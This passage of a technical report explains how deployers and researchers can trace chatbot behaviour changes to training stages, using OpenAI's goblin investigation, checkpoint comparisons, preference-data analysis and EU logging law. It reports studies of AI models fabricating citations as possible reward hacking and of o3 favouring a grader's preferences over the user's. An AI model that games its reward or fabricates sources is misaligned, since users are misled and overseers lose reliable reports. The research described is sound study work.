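The changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general decline. Anthropic writes that at first the complaints were hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback and its own evaluations did not reproduce the problems. Someone who measured answer length after 16 April could have attributed the cap's effect to a new reward that penalised long answers. Adding a classifier can mislead in the same way, because it can increase the number of declined requests without any change to the model.

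Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, asked open models factual questions with and without a request for at least two citations. In models that had received training after pretraining, the request raised the estimated share of answers with a fabricated citation from 34 to 74 per cent. A deployer that added a similar request to its system prompt could see fabrications double without any change in the model's weights.

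If a deployer changes its prompt and its model at the same time, it can separate the two effects by testing all four combinations, as long as the old model is still available. These invented figures give the share of answers that contain a bulleted list:

| | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 30% | 50% |
| New model | 35% | 60% |

The new prompt alone adds 20 percentage points and the new model alone adds 5. Another 5 appear only when both change. But the new model's contribution could come from any of its training stages, or from the software that serves it. Similarly, logprob tracking can show when a change happened but not what caused it.

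### OpenAI's goblin investigation

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company traced a habit to one reward signal. Starting with GPT-5.1, its models increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. In November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI began to check for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked for "goblin" and "gremlin" to be included. Since the launch of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175 per cent and its use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent, but these increases did not seem alarming at the time.

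Mentions of "goblin" rose further with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI found that they were concentrated in "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's optional personalities. Its system prompt described a playful mentor who enjoys the strangeness of the world. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of the mentions. By those figures, an average Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many mentions as an average response without that personality.

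OpenAI says that the system prompt partly explained the quirk. But mentions also seemed to be increasing from one model release to the next, so OpenAI suspected the training behind the personalities. It used Codex, its coding tool, to help compare reinforcement learning samples that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with samples from the same task that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style stood out because it tended to score the samples with creature words higher in 76.2 per cent of the datasets. Comparing answers to the same task rules out differences between tasks as the explanation. But the answers with goblins may have been more playful in other ways too, so the comparison does not prove that the word itself raised the score.

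OpenAI had applied this reward only to samples with the Nerdy prompt, but it found that mentions rose during training by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. It concluded that the habit had spread from the Nerdy training to the model's general behaviour.

Reusing the model's own answers as training data probably helped the habit spread. The reward favoured playful answers, some of which mentioned creatures, so the model mentioned creatures more often. Some of its answers then became data for supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data. It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as verbal tics, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

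OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4 Thinking's traffic dropped. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words from the training data. Those two changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which was already in training. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality but still mentioned creatures more often than GPT-5.4. For Codex, OpenAI added a standing instruction not to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless clearly relevant (quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*). Retiring the personality and adding the instruction changed only the prompts. A deployer who saw fewer mentions of goblins after either step could have wrongly concluded that new training had removed the habit.

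| Step | Evidence used | Could a deployer do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Count the words before and after a release | Production answers | Yes, on its own traffic |
| Compare personalities | Production answers and the personality setting | Yes, if it logs the system prompt version |
| Compare rewards for samples with and without the words | Training samples and their reward scores | No |
| Track the words with and without the Nerdy prompt | Samples from throughout training | No |
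| Search the fine-tuning data | Training data | No |

OpenAI used production logs to identify the right personality, but the logs were also consistent with the system prompt being the only cause. The evidence against that explanation came from training records. OpenAI does not report retraining a model with only this reward removed, so the size of the reward's effect is unknown. It also does not say whether human comparisons went into the reward, so the case is better evidence about reinforcement learning in general than about human feedback.

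### Comparing published checkpoints

Outsiders can get closer to the missing comparison with models whose developers publish a checkpoint after each stage. For Tülu 3 8B, for example, the Allen Institute for AI offers `Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT`, `Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-DPO` and the final model. The test has four steps:

1. Choose the prompts before looking at any answers, and include ordinary prompts as well as those that raised the suspicion.
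2. Record the exact version of each checkpoint, and run them all with the same system prompt, chat format and length limit. Use a temperature of 0, or draw several answers per prompt at a fixed temperature.
3. Score all the answers with the same detector, and check it against human labels for each checkpoint.
4. Compare the checkpoint from just before the preference stage with the one from just after it.

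The right pair of checkpoints to compare depends on the training recipe. For Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, it is the supervised fine-tuning checkpoint and the DPO checkpoint. Apertus 1.5, which *Represented but misread* also lists, went through reinforcement learning before DPO, so the pair is the reinforcement learning checkpoint and the DPO checkpoint.

Naboulsi's study followed this design with 900 questions about law, science and medicine. Each of 12 checkpoints answered every question at a temperature of 0 under four versions of the prompt, for a total of 43,200 answers. The table gives the share of answers that contained at least one citation, real or fabricated.

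| Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 21.3% | 61.5% | 79.8% | 80.3% |
| Tülu 3 70B | 18.7% | 66.6% | 84.1% | 84.2% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 5.3% | 54.9% | 76.1% | 76.3% |

The DPO stage added between 17.5 and 21.2 percentage points in each of the three models, while the last stage added almost nothing. Someone with only the base and final versions of Tülu 3 8B would see a rise of 59 points but could not tell that DPO accounted for less than a third of it. Some of the rise from the base model also occurs because base models often do not follow instructions.

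Fabrication increased too, but mostly before DPO. Compared with the base models, the odds that an answer contained a fabricated citation were about 10 times as high after supervised fine-tuning, 17 times as high after DPO, and still 17 times as high after the final stage. The 95 per cent intervals for the first two figures overlap widely (5 to 18 and 9 to 31), so DPO's contribution is uncertain. These results also depend on an imperfect detector. Automatic database lookups agreed with human labels on only 46 per cent of a sample, so a language model with web search rechecked the citations that the lookups had not confirmed.

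Naboulsi concludes that the reward may have caused the fabrications but that the study doesn't prove it. Models that are better at following instructions would also produce more citations when asked for them. Proving it would require changing the reward during training.

The table, from *Olmo 3*, gives the developer's own results for the model. They show that a training stage can affect some behaviours differently from others. Higher scores are better for both chat (AlpacaEval 2) and safety.

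| Model | Measure | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct 7B | AlpacaEval 2 | 21.8 | 43.3 | 40.9 |
| | Safety | 89.5 | 89.9 | 87.6 |
| Instruct 32B (3.1) | AlpacaEval 2 | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |
| | Safety | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 |
| Think 32B (3.1) | AlpacaEval 2 | 69.1 | 78.6 | 69.1 |
| | Safety | 64.8 | 65.3 | 83.6 |

DPO raised the chat scores of all three models by 9.5 to 27.5 points but changed their safety scores by no more than about 3 points. Think 32B became much safer during reinforcement learning, so it would be wrong to attribute its safety to preference training. Its first and last chat scores are close, so a deployer who compared only those two would miss the gain from DPO.

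### What a stage comparison leaves open

A new training stage usually brings new prompts and answers as well as a new method. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) therefore describes comparisons between public checkpoints as observational, and says they do not isolate the effect of one training objective. The Olmo 3 developers ran two experiments that come closer to isolating that effect.

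One experiment separated the effect of the preference pairs from that of the preferred answers alone. The preferred answers came from a strong model, Qwen 3 32B, and the rejected ones from a much weaker model, Qwen 3 0.6B. Before either kind of training, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 70.3 on ten benchmarks. Further supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers alone lowered that average to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs, starting from the same model, raised it to 72.9. The gain therefore came from the contrast between preferred and rejected answers, not from further training on good answers.

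The other experiment skipped the DPO stage. From the same fine-tuned model, reinforcement learning alone reached an average of 71.9, and DPO followed by reinforcement learning reached 74.1. Each result comes from a single run, so the 2.2-point difference is only moderate evidence that the DPO stage helps.

Outsiders can run experiments like these when a developer publishes its code and data. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) trained a modified model and a control through OLMo 2's later training stages using the Allen Institute's scripts. It also used the institute's public logs to find that the original fine-tuning had summed the loss over tokens, while its own had averaged it.

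Results for one behaviour do not predict those for another. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) tracked unintended habits that Tülu 3 had picked up in supervised fine-tuning. DPO and reinforcement learning strengthened some and weakened others, with no clear pattern, but generally did not remove them. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) studied how Olmo 3 models choose between risky options and found no systematic change from DPO or the final training stage. It suggests that supervised fine-tuning is the main source of the difference between the Think and Instruct models.

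For many open-weight models, outsiders can compare only the base model with the final one. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026) makes this comparison for Gemma 4, Ministral 3 and Qwen models, and notes that their final versions may combine supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning in unknown proportions. Outsiders can't make even this comparison for a closed model. A deployer can test a similar open model instead, but the result shows only what one published recipe does and can't establish what happened in the deployer's own model.

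Providers can also compare checkpoints from within a stage. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took several checkpoints from a reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3 and fine-tuned two copies of each on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that preferred a certain coding style and another authority, such as the user, that preferred the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The two copies' coding styles differed more at late checkpoints than at early ones, in the direction that the grader supposedly preferred. The run trained capabilities rather than human preferences, but the comparison shows how a provider can watch a tendency grow during training.

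### Describing what preference data rewards

If the preference pairs are public, researchers can look for the behaviour in them. They cannot start from an answer and look up the pairs behind it, because a model's weights contain no links back to its training data, as *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) explains. But they can work out which features of an answer tended to be preferred.

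Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, a study first posted in October 2025, do this without deciding in advance which features to look for:

1. The software computes embeddings of both answers in a pair and subtracts one from the other.
2. A *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that describes its input with a few active features, learns 32 features for the whole dataset. About four are active for a typical pair.
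3. A language model reads pairs in which a feature is strong and describes it in words. Another model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers drop descriptions that do not match the feature.
4. A logistic regression estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of being preferred, after accounting for length.

The first three steps show, without using the labels, which preferences a dataset can measure, since raters cannot express a preference about something that never differs between the two answers. The last step uses the labels to show which preferences the raters expressed. The table gives some of the results, including two for Community Alignment, a dataset of conversations about values.

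| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| HH-RLHF | Helps with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises practical steps over advice about mindset | +17 |
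| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |

The LMArena result probably explains the drop in safety that Ivison and colleagues measured after training on votes from that site, then called Chatbot Arena. Movva and colleagues found that many of the refusals had correctly declined toxic requests, while the winning answers often contained unsafe content. They tested the link by reversing the labels on the 1,000 pairs where this feature was strongest. On a benchmark where guessing would score 25 per cent, a reward model trained on the original votes chose the safe answer 8.9 per cent of the time, and one trained with the reversed labels chose it 46.2 per cent of the time. This shows that the pairs affect the reward model, but not how much they would change a language model trained with it.

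The other features are correlations and can be misread. Answers about sustainability scored low, and the examples suggest this was because the topic was irrelevant to the prompts. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely reason, since three-quarters of the Community Alignment raters described themselves as politically centre or left. A reward model could still learn to mark down sustainability in answers where it is relevant.

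The features are also incomplete. When used to predict which answer people chose, they achieved about two-thirds of a reward model's improvement over chance. When raters had given written reasons, 60 per cent of the explanations matched at least one feature active for that pair of answers, compared with 33 per cent for randomly chosen inactive features.

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) earlier used language models to turn preference data into written principles. In Movva and colleagues' own comparison, their method found more than 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences, and the older method missed the preference against refusals in the LMArena votes. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) found a small set of preferences that applies across datasets and topics, but Movva and colleagues found that most preferences were specific to one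 dataset. A deployer should therefore be cautious about using one public dataset to explain a model trained on another.

Preference training is a likely cause of a feature if the feature is more common in the preferred answers than in the rejected ones, and also more common in the model's answers after training than before. The two findings together are stronger evidence than either alone. Retraining the model without those preference pairs would test the cause directly.

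### The records that would help, and what providers disclose

Most deployers cannot retrain the model they use, but a few training records would answer many of their questions.

| Record | What a deployer could learn |
|---|---|
| Version of the preference data | Whether pairs that favour the behaviour were added between two model versions |
| Instructions for raters or model judges | Whether the provider asked for the behaviour, for example by ranking harmlessness above helpfulness |
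| Reward-model version, with scores for sample answers | Whether the reward favoured the behaviour, as in the goblin case |
| β and the reference model | How large an implicit reward a log-ratio represents |
| Results after each stage on the same prompts | When the behaviour appeared |

The Olmo 3 developers publish much of this, including their preference data and results after each stage. For example, their source list for the Think models' DPO data shows that about 6 per cent of the 200,000 prompts came from safety datasets.

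System cards for closed models contain far less about training. Those for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra describe it only in general terms. OpenAI's launch announcement, *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna*, adds only that the company trained those two models with "similar methods" to Astra's. System cards also report test results for finished models, which can help a deployer confirm that behaviour changed between versions, but not identify which training stage caused the change.

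In the EU, Article 53 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document them. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) includes a standard documentation form for companies that sign it. According to The Decoder, the form covers training methods and data sources, and providers must give the documentation on request to the EU's AI Office and to downstream providers, the businesses that build a model into their own systems. The form specifies who receives each item, and not every recipient gets all of them.

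The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* requires little detail about preference training. In the copy published by Dastra, the item on the training process calls for "a general description of the main steps or stages". A provider could answer that it used supervised fine-tuning and then RLHF, without giving β, the version of the reward model or the results of each stage. Another item covers earlier models that the new one modifies, but only if they were already on the market. The reference model for preference training is often an unreleased internal checkpoint, so it would not appear there.

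Providers must also publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* describes a narrative account that lists the main data collections, partly so copyright holders can protect their rights. The summary might name a preference dataset but would not show which answers raters chose or why. A deployer who needs that information has to negotiate for it or use a model whose developer publishes it.

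## Keeping the records: law, privacy and tamper evidence

To compare a model's behaviour over time, a deployer has to keep records for months, and those records often include what people typed. EU law will soon require some organisations to keep logs, while data protection law limits what they may keep. In a dispute, someone may also need to check that nobody has altered the records.

### What the AI Act requires

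The AI Act's logging rules apply only to *high-risk* AI systems. Some of these are built into products already subject to EU safety law, and others are stand-alone systems used in sensitive fields. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services among these fields. Most chat products are not high-risk because they are meant for other uses. An assistant that answers questions about printers is unlikely to be high-risk, but a system that uses the same model to rank job applicants probably would be.

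| Article | Who has the duty | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider, when designing the system | Make the system able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26(6) | Deployer | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

activeMind.legal's *Article 19* and the European Commission's *Article 26* both require logs to be kept for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise.

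The Act uses "provider" for whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name. A company that builds a recruitment tool on Claude and sells it is the tool's provider, though it is only a deployer of Claude. An employer that uses the tool is the tool's deployer.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) sets the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The Omnibus did not change the wording of Articles 12, 19 and 26.

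A system on the market before the rules start to apply to it is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. It is unclear whether replacing the language model inside a product would count as a significant change.

Article 12 leaves the content of the logs largely open. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring after sale, and to the deployer's monitoring in use (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 12*). Only remote biometric identification systems have a list of minimum fields, such as the start and end of each use and the people who verified the result. Reward scores, log-ratios and preference data don't appear in the article, so a company could comply fully and still have no record that helps trace a behaviour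 to preference training.

It doesn't mention the model version either, but the first purpose is a good reason to log that version. A *substantial modification* is an unplanned change that affects the system's compliance or its intended purpose. A recruitment tool that calls a model through an alias could undergo such a change without its provider noticing.

### Two unfinished logging standards

Companies that follow a *harmonised standard*, one listed in the EU's Official Journal, are presumed to comply with the parts of the Act it covers. Two standards on logging are in preparation. The international one, ISO/IEC 24970, describes common logging capabilities, requirements and an information model, for use with a risk management system, according to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*. The European draft, prEN 18229-1, builds on ISO/IEC 24970 and connects it to the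 Act.

Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June that the international standard was at final draft and the European one at enquiry, the stage when national standards bodies review a draft. The international standard may be out by now, since DIN calls it ISO/IEC 24970:2026 in *Artificial intelligence*, a page on the German version, but StandICT.eu still lists it as a final draft. The catalogue entry for CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* gives a publication date of 30 May 2027, only six months before the first logging duties begin.

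Neither can yet give a company the presumption of compliance. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, reports that only one harmonised standard for the Act, on quality management, had appeared by then.

The contents list of the European draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), follows Article 12 closely. It has sections on choosing which events to log and reviewing that choice, storage and retention, and log protection and privacy. Others cover events that point to hazards or substantial modifications, and the special rules for biometric systems. No heading covers how a model was trained.

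### An audit trail that reaches back to training

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes an audit trail that includes training. It is a single chronological list of events across a model's lifecycle, and it records people's decisions as well as technical steps.

| Source | Examples of event types |
|---|---|
| Training | `FineTuneStart`, `Evaluation`, `CheckpointSaved` |
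| Deployment | `DeploymentCompleted`, `ServingConfigChanged` |
| Operation | `InferenceRequestMetadata`, `GuardrailTriggered`, `IncidentOpened` |
| People | `Approval`, `RiskWaiver`, `Attestation` |

Each event has a time, an actor and whichever shared identifiers apply: `model_id`, `dataset_id` and `deployment_id`. These identifiers connect a deployment to its training. Suppose a user complains about an answer from the deployment `helpdesk-eu`. An investigator finds the last `DeploymentCompleted` event before the complaint, where the `model_id` is `assistant-7`. In the training events for `assistant-7`, the investigator finds the preference dataset `prefs-v3`. If the previous model used `prefs-v2`, the new preference data is one possible cause.

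When training uses human feedback, Ojewale and colleagues want the audit trail to record how the feedback was collected, the preference datasets and reward models it produced, and the training runs that used them. Their basic event format has no separate field for a reward model, so a provider would have to give the reward model its own `model_id` or record it in the free-form `details` field.

Only the provider can record most of these events. When it won't share them, Ojewale and colleagues suggest publishing a signed reference to an event with a few harmless fields, such as the model version and a hash of the dataset. A deployer that saw different dataset hashes for two model versions would know that the preference data had changed but not how, because removing even one duplicate pair would change the hash.

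The researchers built a small open-source Python library to show that the design is practical. They used invented cases in their paper and did not study how organisations would use such trails, which they left to future work.

### A three-event chain

To reveal tampering, each event stores its own hash and the hash of the event before it. The library computes an event's hash by applying SHA-256, a standard hash function, to the event's content and the previous hash. The first event uses the word "GENESIS" as its previous hash.

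We can illustrate this with a much simpler hash function, which treats each event's content as a number, adds three times the previous hash, and keeps the last three digits. GENESIS is 100 in this example.

| Event | Content | Previous hash | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Provider registers `prefs-v3` | 214 | 100 | 214 + 300 = 514 | 514 |
| 2. Provider trains `assistant-7` on `prefs-v3` | 385 | 514 | 385 + 1,542 = 1,927 | 927 |
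| 3. Provider deploys `assistant-7` | 460 | 927 | 460 + 2,781 = 3,241 | 241 |

Suppose someone tries to hide the use of `prefs-v3` by editing event 2 to name `prefs-v2`, which changes the event's content from 385 to 384. An auditor repeats the calculations from the start and looks for the first mismatch.

| Tampering | What the auditor finds |
|---|---|
| Edit event 2 only | Its hash should be 926 but is 927 |
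| Edit event 2 and correct its hash to 926 | Event 3 still gives 927 as the previous hash |
| Delete event 2 | Event 3 gives 927 as the previous hash, but event 1's hash is 514 |
| Edit event 2 and recalculate everything after it | No mismatch; the last hash is now 238 |
| Delete event 3 | No mismatch; the last hash is now 927 |
| Record the wrong dataset in event 2 from the beginning | No mismatch |

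Anyone who can rewrite the whole file can therefore defeat a simple chain, and deleting the latest events is even easier. The remedy is to keep a copy of the last hash where the forger cannot change it. Ojewale and colleagues suggest external timestamping services and signatures from whoever writes each event. If an outside service had recorded 241, the auditor would notice both the rewritten chain and the missing last event. Events added after the last outside copy would still be unprotected.

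The chain cannot show that an entry was true when someone recorded it, or that nobody left an event out. A signature identifies who made the entry, so investigators at least have someone to ask.

A busy service can hash each day's log file and add that one hash to the trail, instead of chaining every call. A later mismatch would show that the day's file had changed, but not which record.

Even a complete and honest trail offers, in its designers' words, "chronological and structural traceability but not causal explanation". In the Claude Code episode, for example, a trail could have listed the new reasoning setting and the new system prompt, with the people who approved them, but the bug would probably have appeared only as an ordinary software release. Investigators would have had fewer possible causes to check, but would still have needed experiments to find out which change caused which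 complaint.

### What each privacy choice rules out

Full text is the most useful record. A deployer that has it can run a better refusal detector on last year's answers, or compute log-ratios if the provider later releases a reference model. But users type in medical details, passwords and other people's messages. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need for their purpose, and to keep it no longer than necessary.

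Ojewale and colleagues advise preferring metadata to raw text and redacting or aggregating the rest. They also warn that logs should not become an excuse for watching workers or users. This could easily happen when an employer logs its staff's questions to an assistant.

Each way of reducing the risk removes some later uses of the log:

| Choice | Still possible | No longer possible |
|---|---|---|
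| Keep metadata only | Count classifier blocks, errors and model versions | Find trained refusals or measure style |
| Score the answer, then delete it | Follow the same score over time | Check the scorer's mistakes or use a new scorer |
| Keep a hash instead of the text | Confirm that someone's copy is exact | Read, measure or rescore the answer |
| Redact the text | Judge most refusals, length and tone | Compute exact log-ratios |
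| Restrict access to the full text | Everything, for people with permission | Routine checks by anyone else |
| Have the provider keep nothing (zero retention) | Everything that the deployer's own log supports | Ask the provider for a lost record |

A deployer that deletes text after scoring it cannot score it again when the scorer changes. Suppose a deployer installs a new refusal classifier on 1 June and the measured refusal rate rises from 3 to 5 per cent. It can check whether the rise comes from the classifier by running the new one on answers from May, but only if it kept some. Sending the old prompts again would not recover the old answers.

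Replacing "Maria" with "[NAME]" in a prompt can change every log probability in the answer, so a deployer that wants log-ratios should compute them before redacting. Redaction can also hide the reason for a refusal, for instance if the software removes the name of the drug that triggered it.

Hashing a field doesn't always make it anonymous. Someone who suspects that the field contains a ten-digit phone number can hash all 10 billion possibilities and look for a match, which takes a modern graphics card seconds. Including a secret key in the calculation stops outsiders from doing this, but the deployer, who has the key, still can, so the hash may still count as personal data.

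Deleting data can conflict with tamper evidence. If a chained record contains a user's message and the deployer erases it at the user's request, the chain breaks just as it would after tampering. The deployer can avoid this by putting only a hash of the message in the chain and storing the text elsewhere. In Ojewale and colleagues' design, for example, events can hold hashes and point to fuller logs with stricter access. Their library doesn't provide confidentiality, so a deployer would have to add encryption and access controls, and should also log who reads the text.

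### A tiered scheme

A deployer can reconcile most of these needs by keeping brief records of all calls and detailed records of a few. The periods below are examples, but the deployer of a high-risk system would have to keep the system's logs for at least six months, unless data protection law provides otherwise.

| Tier | Which calls | What to keep | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata | All | Time, model version, prompt version, settings, stop reason, scores with the scorer's version, keyed hash of the answer | 13 months |
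| Text | A random sample | Redacted prompt and answer | 6 months |
| Full detail | Incidents | Unredacted conversation, exact tokens, tool calls, any log probabilities | Until the investigation and any legal claim end |

Keeping records for thirteen months allows a comparison with the same month a year earlier. Detecting a rise in refusals from 2 to 3 per cent requires a sample of 3,800 calls per period. A service with 50,000 calls a month would have to sample about 8 per cent of them for monthly comparisons, while one with a million calls a day would collect enough in half a day at 1 per cent. The software should choose the calls at random before anyone sees the answers, or the sample will over-represent calls with odd-looking answers.

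The third tier is difficult because incidents often come to light late. In one of Ojewale and colleagues' invented cases, a bank learns only months afterwards that its assistant recommended an unsuitable mortgage. A deployer can keep the encrypted full text of every call for, say, 30 days and then delete everything except the sample and known incidents, but 30 days would have been too short for this bank.

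A 1 per cent sample has a 1 per cent chance of containing any particular answer. If the same fault affected 100 separate conversations, the sample would have a 63 per cent chance of including at least one of them, and with 500 the chance is over 99 per cent. Sampling therefore preserves evidence of recurring behaviour, including any that comes from training, but will probably miss a single mistake. The customer may have a copy of that answer, and the hash in the first tier can confirm that it is genuine. The copy has to match exactly, so a lost line break would make the check fail.

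The deployer also needs a way to suspend deletion. Under Article 26, a deployer that identifies a serious incident with a high-risk system must immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. The authorities may ask for evidence. The Omnibus allows the EU's AI Office to order some companies to retain data, mainly those that develop both a model and the system built on it.

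Fixed test prompts avoid most of this conflict. If the deployer writes them itself instead of copying users' messages, it can leave out personal data and keep the prompts, answers, exact tokens and log probabilities indefinitely. When a better detector or a reference model becomes available, the deployer can use these records to rescore every model version it has tested on the same prompts.
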